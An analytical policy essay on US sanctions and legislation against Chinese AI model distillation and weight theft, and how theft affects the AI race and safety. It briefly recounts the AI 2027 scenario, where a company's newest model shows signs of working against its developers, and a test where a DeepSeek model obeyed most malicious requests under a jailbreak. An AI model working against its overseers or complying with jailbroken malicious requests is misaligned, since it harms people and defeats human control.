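Except for the Entity List, the older measures depend on the use of computers. The executive order and the European regimes would be hard to apply to an engineer who photographs a paper notebook and sells the pictures, but PAIPA covers any theft of a trade secret. PAIPA added little against Operation Zero, because the Treasury could already freeze its property under the executive order. PAIPA would matter more against a company that recruited a dishonest employee.

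The EU has used its cyber sanctions regime in at least one case that concerned companies' confidential data. In July 2020 it sanctioned two Chinese men and a company over the APT10 group's break-ins, 19 months after American prosecutors charged one of the men. European sanctions are slow because 27 governments must agree to them, but a listing can be challenged in court, which gives the accused a better chance to answer the evidence.

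### The threat to Chinese AI companies

After the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on X that "open source is not open season on American IP". He said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" when Chinese firms' covert distillation became theft, according to NDTV's *China Accuses US Of "AI Hegemonism" Amid Row Over Copied Models*.

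PAIPA is hard to apply to distillation because it uses the ordinary legal definition of a trade secret, which a model's answers may not meet. Executive Order 13694 is easier to apply because it covers confidential business information, which need not be a trade secret, though officials would still have to explain why answering a question discloses something confidential. The Entity List has neither problem because the committee doesn't have to find that anyone broke a law.

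As of early December 2026, the US government appears not to have listed any company for distillation. Before November, the Commerce Department had last added companies to the Entity List in October 2025, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*, so none of the year's accusations had led to a listing there. Alibaba is among the companies accused of distillation, and the seven companies Commerce added on 23 November included Apex, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore. But Commerce cited a "significant risk" of diverting advanced chips to unauthorised users, and did not state in the rule that any diversion had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). Alibaba called the listing erroneous and promised to use "all legal avenues", according to CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal*.

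Z.AI, another company that US agencies accused in September, kept releasing models after Commerce added it to the Entity List in January 2025. Commerce said the company was helping to modernise China's military.

In October the U.S. government ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using AI from Chinese companies. This is the only broad penalty so far, and it was not tied to proof of distillation. China's commerce ministry called the order discriminatory, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

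### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

In April Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced a bill, H.R. 8283, that would let the government punish distillation without proving theft of a trade secret. It targets "model extraction attacks", meaning the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. Under U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), the text as introduced, the process would run as follows:

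1. Within 180 days, the State Department and other agencies would assess which foreign companies had carried out such attacks, and which had sold false accounts to the attackers.
2. The State Department would publish a list of attackers and could keep it online for up to five years.
3. Within 210 days, the committee that runs the Entity List would have to vote on adding companies that carried out or assisted attacks after the first assessment.
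4. The president could freeze the property of any company the agencies had identified, but would not have to.

The third step's timetable is odd because the agencies could take 180 days over the first assessment, leaving as little as 30 days for new attacks to happen and the committee to vote on them. A company that stopped distilling in time would avoid the compulsory vote, although the president could still freeze its property for what it had done earlier. This would in effect warn companies to stop, whether or not the drafters intended it.

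The government can already do much of this without a new law. The committee can add companies to the Entity List, and the president can order sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the 1977 law behind most US sanctions. Just Security published a proposal to do both in stages, starting with existing powers. The bill would add a duty to investigate and vote, a public list, and a confidential channel for AI companies to share evidence.

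The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended the bill and approved it by 43 votes to 0 (The Lobby News, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*). In mid-November, Hansen was still urging Congress to pass it (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, 2026). If it hasn't become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. A milder bipartisan proposal from October would instead have NIST, the government's standards institute, write guidance on distillation (Johnson, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026).

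### For and against the bill

Supporters say distillation is too cheap to stop without penalties. Closing accounts does little to stop a distiller if a reseller can open new ones the next day. FDD Action (2026), a group lobbying for the bill, also sees distillation as a way around export controls, because copying abilities takes fewer chips than developing them.

Deterrence depends on both the size of the penalty and the chance of incurring it. Suppose distillation saves a company $100 million and the company sees a one in five chance of being caught and sanctioned. The sanctions deter it only if they would cost it more than $500 million. Losing access to American chips and cloud services might well cost that much, whereas being named on a public list might even be good publicity at home.

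Leaving sanctions to the president's discretion also gives him leverage. He can withhold them if a company closes its false accounts, or lift them after it reforms. But discretion also makes the threat of sanctions less credible. More than four months after Bessent's threat, the United States had sanctioned no company for distillation, and a company that expects the White House to protect a trade truce will take such threats less seriously. PAIPA's mandatory wording hasn't solved this, because the president must first decide that someone meets the criteria, and by early December that had happened only twice.

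The most serious objection is to the bill's definition of an attack. As introduced, the bill would treat extraction as an attack if it used false credentials, evaded access controls, or merely broke terms of service that prohibit training other models. It would cover any foreigner who did this, not just companies in China or Russia. A graduate student in Zurich who trained a small model on a few thousand of Claude's answers could be covered, and an AI company could widen the scope of federal sanctions by rewriting its customer agreement.

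Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) supports action against large-scale extraction but wants changes to protect legitimate research. According to 何's *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (2026), one remedy is to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. This narrower definition seems clearly better, and it would still cover the campaigns that Anthropic described.

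Critics also think the bill would let the government publicly name a company on too little evidence. Officials could infer a company's purpose from the volume and timing of its queries, which often have innocent explanations. Much of the evidence would come from American companies that compete with the accused, and the State Department could not publish their confidential information without permission. A company might therefore be listed without being able to see why. The critics want a public summary of the evidence for each accusation. This would be a modest safeguard, and the impossible dates in the agencies' September advisory show that it is necessary.

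Much of the practical burden would fall on American cloud providers. If the president froze Moonshot's property, they could not sell computing power to Moonshot or to any company in which it held at least half the shares. The Treasury can fine a business that breaks sanctions by mistake, so providers would have to investigate customers more closely. This would be difficult because resellers are paid to hide who the customer is, and it would be hardest for smaller providers.

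American start-ups that build on Chinese open models have their own reason to object, because they chose those models partly for their price. The Chinese state-run Global Times' *China slams US' planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026) mentioned nearly 200 US start-ups that opposed a cut-off. Beijing has an obvious interest in publicising their opposition, but a cut-off would still cost the start-ups money.

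### After the weights are public

Sanctions have limited effect on a model that anyone can download. A start-up that already has a copy of Kimi K3's weights can run them on its own servers without paying or contacting Moonshot, so freezing Moonshot's bank account wouldn't affect that copy.

The government might not be able to ban the copy either. The 1977 sanctions law exempts "information or informational materials" from its main powers, and published weights might qualify. In 2024 an appeals court ruled that the Treasury could not sanction the unchangeable programs behind Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. The court held that the programs were not property because nobody could own or control them. Weights are different if their maker keeps some rights under a licence, and no court seems to have decided how far that reasoning applies to weights.

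The Treasury couldn't make Operation Zero's customers give back the exploits, just as it couldn't make someone give back stolen model weights. But a software company that learns of a flaw can patch it so that the exploit stops working on updated computers, while no one can disable a downloaded model this way.

Sanctions can still reduce what a company earns from a model after it publishes the weights. Moonshot could lose American customers who pay it to run K3 for them, and it would find it harder to raise money and rent computers for its next model. Sanctions would have the greatest effect if the government imposed them before the weights were published, but Moonshot released K3 within weeks of the alleged copying.

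### Do sanctions change behaviour?

The evidence on whether cyber sanctions work is mixed and comes mostly from a handful of cases. After the United States sanctioned the Russian criminal group Evil Corp in 2019, the group had more trouble collecting ransoms because victims feared breaking the law by paying. It responded by switching to other gangs' ransomware to hide its identity. The spyware maker Intellexa seemed to scale back its operations after US sanctions in March 2024, but by that September the security firm Recorded Future had found new servers linked to its software. The Israeli spyware company NSO Group ran into serious financial trouble after the United States put it on the Entity List in 2021, but it kept operating.

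Sandvine, the Canadian company that reformed to get off the Entity List, is the best example of the intended effect. It depended on Western suppliers and customers, whereas a criminal gang can evade sanctions by changing its name. Operation Zero is more like the gang, since it claims to resell only to buyers outside NATO. The sanctions may matter more to its suppliers, because an American who sells it an exploit now risks prosecution even if he discovered the flaw himself and stole nothing.

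Chinese AI companies fall between these cases because many rely on American chips in overseas data centres. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access completely. One of the newspaper's sources also said that better safeguards at American laboratories had helped delay Z.AI's next flagship model. If that is right, the laboratories' own defences have done more against distillation than any sanction, although Z.AI also had computing problems, which makes it hard to tell how much the safeguards contributed to the delay.

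### China's promised countermeasures

China has promised to retaliate each time the United States has raised the subject. In July, its commerce ministry threatened "all necessary measures" against any action that substantively harmed Chinese interests. After the September advisory, it promised firm countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). It objected again in October, when the United States sanctioned Zhisuan and MiraclePlus.

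China has so far held back from retaliating. On 24 November, a day after the Alibaba subsidiary's listing, it extended a pause on restricting exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Manufacturers need these materials for chips and military equipment. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* quotes Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, as saying that China was being patient but had "many options".

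China could end that pause, or use its own list of "unreliable" foreign companies, as it did in 2025 against Illumina, an American maker of gene-sequencing machines. Neither step would do much direct harm to Anthropic, because it doesn't sell Claude in China. Retaliation for punishing distillation would mainly hurt American manufacturers that had no part in the dispute, so they would have a reason to lobby against sanctions, and Beijing would have a reason to threaten retaliation.

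## Effects on the race to develop AI

Supporters of penalties for AI theft often argue that they would make the race to develop AI safer. The argument has three premises, the last of which usually goes unstated:

1. Theft lets a follower catch up with the leader sooner.
2. A leader with a smaller lead has less time to spend on safety.
3. Preventing or punishing theft preserves the lead without creating some other danger.

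Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in February 2025 that the United States should use export controls to keep a two-year lead over China and spend part of that lead on safety, according to Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa*. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) extended the argument to distillation. It says that if Chinese laboratories are close behind, companies will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate. It adds that closing loopholes in the chip controls and stopping distillation might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

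### A leader twelve months ahead

How much a theft helps depends on what the thief takes. Suppose two companies each finish a new model every six months, and each of the follower's models matches one that the leader finished a year earlier. At month 0, just after the leader finishes a model, the follower takes one of three things:

- **Weights:** it copies the leader's newest model.
- **A training method:** this makes each of its later models better by four months' worth of progress. It would have needed two years to find the method itself.
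- **Answers, for distillation:** these improve its latest model by three months' worth of progress, but only in the skills it asks about. It repeats this with each new model the leader releases.

| What the follower takes | Gap after 2 months | Gap after 8 months | Gap after 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Weights | None | 6 months | 12 months |
| Training method | 12 months | 8 months | 8 months |
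| Answers | 9 months | 9 months | 9 months |

The stolen weights bring the follower level with the leader immediately, but only until the leader's next model arrives in month 6. By month 12, the follower's own research has produced a model as good as the stolen one, and the gap is back to a year. The method doesn't help until the follower finishes its next training run, but it keeps helping after that. Distillation gives the smallest gain, and the follower has to keep renewing it. If the provider closed the follower's accounts in month 3, the answers already collected would become less useful as the follower's own models approached the ability of the model that produced them.

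The follower's computing power can change these results a lot. With a tenth of the leader's chips, it can run only about a tenth as many copies of the stolen model, so it gets much less work out of it. This matters most if the follower uses the copies for AI research. If they speed up its research by half, it does 18 months' work in the year after the theft, and the gap after 14 months is 6 months instead of 12. If a shortage of chips limits the speed-up to 10%, the gap is nearly 11 months. A stolen method also needs chips, because the follower has to train a model with it. Anthropic notes that even distillation takes a minimum amount of computing power to do well.

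The leader's schedule matters just as much, because the thief is level with the leader only until the leader's next model arrives. If that model arrives in month 9 instead of month 3, the thief is level for nine months instead of three.

### How much copying has helped

Nobody has publicly confirmed that a state stole a frontier model's weights, so the available evidence is about distillation. The White House's April memorandum, as reported by Asia Times, said that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" but let foreign companies release products that seem comparable on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. The day after the memorandum, DeepSeek released its V4 model and estimated that it was three to six months behind the best American models.

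If the White House is right, the real gap is wider than benchmark scores suggest. That doesn't entirely defeat the first premise, because pressure on the leader depends on how close it thinks its rivals are. An American company could still rush because a rival's model looks nearly as good, even if it isn't.

People with inside knowledge disagree about how much distillation contributes to Chinese models' progress. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason those models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design, according to The Straits Times. Both sides have a stake in the answer. The researchers who credited Moonshot's own innovations for Kimi K3 had less at stake, but they hadn't seen the model's training data. Just Security, which favours sanctions,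 concedes that the public record doesn't show how central distillation is to any particular laboratory.

Losing access to chips seems to slow Chinese developers more than making distillation harder does. Better American safeguards against distillation helped to delay Z.AI's flagship GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters that was due in November 2026. The company still hoped to release it by the end of the year, according to The Business Times. But a US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, and could push the release into early 2027 or later. On this account, the safeguards helped to cause a delay of weeks, and the loss of chips might add months. Moonshot has also forecast slower releases without overseas chips.

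This is one report with anonymous sources, and the safeguards may have a greater effect over time. Z.AI also launched another model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November. It has 750 billion parameters, and the company says a new design lets it match models about three or four times its size. If that is true, good engineering can make up for some of what Z.AI lost.

Copying can also help companies that did not do it. Just Security cites an analysis arguing that abilities extracted by a few Chinese laboratories spread to others through open-weight models and published techniques. But a company that relies on distillation has trouble surpassing the model it copies. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who had trained a model on OpenAI's answers warned that too much distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

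The first premise is probably true, but the published evidence suggests that distillation has saved Chinese companies months, not years. Stolen weights could briefly give them a much larger advantage.

### Does a longer lead buy safety?

The best-known mathematical treatment of the second premise is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models a race between teams to be the first to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The chance that the winner's AI causes a disaster is 1 − s.

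A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, they know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by d. To overtake, the follower has to cut its own safety to just under s − d, which is then also roughly its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). It will hold back as long as

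s(1 − e) ≥ s − d, which simplifies to s ≤ d/e

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of d/e, capped at 1. A higher level would tempt the follower to cut corners on safety and overtake the leader.

| Situation | Lead (d) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (d/e) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Theft halves the lead | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Theft halves the lead, but relations improve | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
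| Penalties prevent the theft but worsen relations | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |

The second row supports the premise, since halving the lead halves the leader's safety. But hostility matters as much as the lead does. In the last row, penalties that prevent the theft still leave the race more dangerous than at the start, though less dangerous than if the theft had happened. Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities, so a spy who learns only that a rival is close could make the race more dangerous without stealing anything useful.

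The political scientist Jeffrey Ding isn't convinced that a large American lead would be safer. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he quotes a passage from the same paper saying that extra teams can sometimes reduce the danger, but this passage is about the number of teams and doesn't contradict the result about the size of the lead.

I think the larger problem is which lead counts.

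An American company worries about its nearest competitor, which is usually another American company. Amodei says that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. If a company is three months ahead of its closest American rival and nine months ahead of its closest Chinese one, stopping all Chinese theft would still leave it only three months ahead of the American rival. The lead over Chinese companies becomes important only if American companies agree to slow down together or their government makes them.

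A lead gives a company room to be more cautious, but nothing forces the company to use it for safety rather than to get further ahead. METR, an outside group, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

### Stolen weights and threatened sabotage

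Armstrong and colleagues left theft out of their model, so it doesn't cover attribution. Two 2025 publications address theft and retaliation more directly.

In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, Chinese spies steal the weights of an American company's best model in February 2027. A monitoring program detects the transfer, which bears unmistakable signs of a state operation. The US president authorises cyberattacks on the Chinese developer, but they do little damage, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan.

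As in the example of the twelve-month lead, the stolen model soon falls behind, because the American company has more chips and uses its own copy to build a better successor. But the Chinese developer stays close, and when the Americans find signs that their newest model is working against them, the main argument for carrying on is that China is only about two months behind. The story shows how the second premise could come true, but it isn't evidence that it will, because its events are invented. Attribution is also very easy in the story, where nobody spends months wondering whether China was the thief.

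*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence it calls "mutual assured AI malfunction". A state that seems about to use AI to dominate other states should expect them to sabotage its project, first by hacking and, if that fails, by attacking its data centres. The paper discusses stolen weights mostly as part of a separate problem, how to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and other rogue groups.

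The proposal to restrain the race through threats between rival states conflicts with keeping AI projects secure. Rivals can threaten a project at the right moment only if they know how far it has got, which probably means spying on it, and a spy with good enough access might also take the weights. Perfect security would prevent the theft, but it would also keep rivals from knowing when to make their threats.

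A government whose training run collapses also faces an attribution problem. Large runs can fail for ordinary reasons, so it has to decide whether the run was sabotaged and, if so, by whom. A saboteur who hides well avoids retaliation, but sabotage meant as a warning can't deter a state that doesn't recognize it as one.

### When attribution comes too late

US prosecutors took 32 months to charge Russian officers over the attack on the 2018 Olympics. The government accused Moonshot within about a week of Kimi K3's release but hadn't imposed a penalty more than four months later. Either delay could easily outlast the advantage from stolen weights.

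Suppose the thief's advantage lasts four months, and investigators have a 5% chance each month of establishing who did it. Their chance of succeeding is about 19% within four months (1 − 0.95⁴) and about 71% within two years. Some responses, such as cutting off the chips the thief needs to run the copy, work only in the first four months. Fines and sanctions still hurt two years later, so late attribution can deter a company that has customers or property abroad. It will do much less to deter a government that expects a few months' advantage to decide the race, especially if the stolen model can help build the next one.

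Accusing states sooner, on weaker evidence, also weakens deterrence, because it makes a state more likely to be punished for thefts it didn't commit. If a state expects a 60% chance of punishment when it steals and a 20% chance when it doesn't, stealing raises its risk by only 40 percentage points. If it expects to be punished whether or not it steals, the threat of punishment gives it no reason not to.

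A false accusation could also start a conflict. The hackers behind the Olympic Destroyer malware planted evidence against North Korea, and a third country could steal an American model and plant evidence against China. If the United States then sabotaged a Chinese data centre, China would see the attack as unprovoked and might retaliate, while the real thief would still have the weights. Governments can reduce this risk by starting with reversible steps, such as a private warning or a temporary limit on chip exports, and by avoiding sabotage unless the evidence is very strong.

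### The costs of punishing theft

The third premise fails if penalties make China a more capable or less cooperative rival. Jeffrey Ding argues that chip controls may speed up China's development of its own advanced chips and leave it less exposed to future controls. He expects AI to take a decade or more to change the balance of power, so this risk matters more than it would if the next two years were decisive.

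Anthropic answers that Beijing was investing heavily in chips years before the controls. It cites an analysis that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Recent purchases also suggest that China wants independence whatever Washington does. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they can buy with a licence, as China builds up its own chip industry (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Penalties for theft probably add to China's already strong drive for independence. They may add more when they target distillation, because a laboratory that loses access to American models' answers has to learn to make its own training data, and would then depend less on American progress.

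Secrecy also makes outside evaluation harder at home. Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. thezvi says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not fully delivered, partly because they have intellectual property to protect. Guarding weights needn't interfere much with evaluation, since an evaluator can study a model without taking a copy. Training methods are harder to keep secret, because anyone checking whether a company trained its model safely has to see how the training was done. The conflict between security and cooperation is sharper between countries. Jeffrey Ding points out that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation with China, which would be a particular loss if governments came to rely on monitoring built into chips to verify an agreement.

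Companies can also profit from accusing others of theft. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the laboratories they accuse, and would gain customers if the government drove cheap Chinese models out of the market. A commercial motive doesn't make an accusation false, but it is a good reason to want evidence that outsiders can check.

One safety argument for preventing theft doesn't depend on who leads the race or by how much. Someone who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards, and criminals or terrorists could then use it. The argument applies less clearly to distillation. Anthropic cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models, but the test didn't show that distillation caused the difference.

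### Theft and slowing down

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first main stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was mainly meant to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, Daily Sabah reported. Anthropic had moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment, was moving more than 100 others, and was using highly restricted computing clusters to make its model designs harder to steal. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if progress was unsatisfactory.

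Six weeks is about 23% of a six-month lead, or 12% of a twelve-month one. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much safer the weights become. Suppose that without the delay there is a 40% chance that a rival steals them and wipes out a six-month lead. The expected lead is then 0.6 × 6, or 3.6 months. The delay cuts the lead to about 4.6 months, so the company comes out ahead if better security brings the chance of theft below about 22%. With a twelve-month lead, getting it below about 32% would be enough. (This ignores any benefit from better alignment, which was half the point.)

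Security also matters more for a company that plans to go slowly. A thief who steals the leader's best model stays level with the leader until the leader finishes a better one, so each month of delay keeps the thief level for another month. It makes sense to improve security before slowing down, or at least at the same time.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a complete pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants to keep export controls while seeking coordination with China. His September essay also called for stronger protection against model theft and measures against distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. But the risk of theft weakens the case for racing as well as the case for pausing, because the leader gains very little from building a model first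 if a rival can steal it soon after it is finished.

Distillation also complicates the case against a pause. If it is the main reason Chinese companies keep up, as US officials believe, their progress would slow when American progress did. They could close much of the gap during an American pause, but would struggle to get far ahead. If they could easily overtake American companies, distillation would have to be less important to them than officials say. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes, especially if China had to advance the frontier itself, and that the United States has room to take reasonable precautions.

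### The Trump–Xi meetings

In September, President Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's state-run Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb the country's AI development.

In July, Asia Times expected intellectual property to be near the top of the agenda when Trump hosted Xi Jinping in Washington that September. The two leaders agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", their preferred term for AI, and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. The list of results in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) includes coal and fentanyl chemicals, but not model theft or distillation.

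They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new rule on overseas chips took effect. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He added that this had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

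Neither meeting appears to have produced anything like the 2015 pledge against stealing trade secrets. Washington could still use the incident channel after a theft to ask Beijing for an explanation before retaliating, but the two governments would first have to agree that a suspected theft counts as an incident. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.
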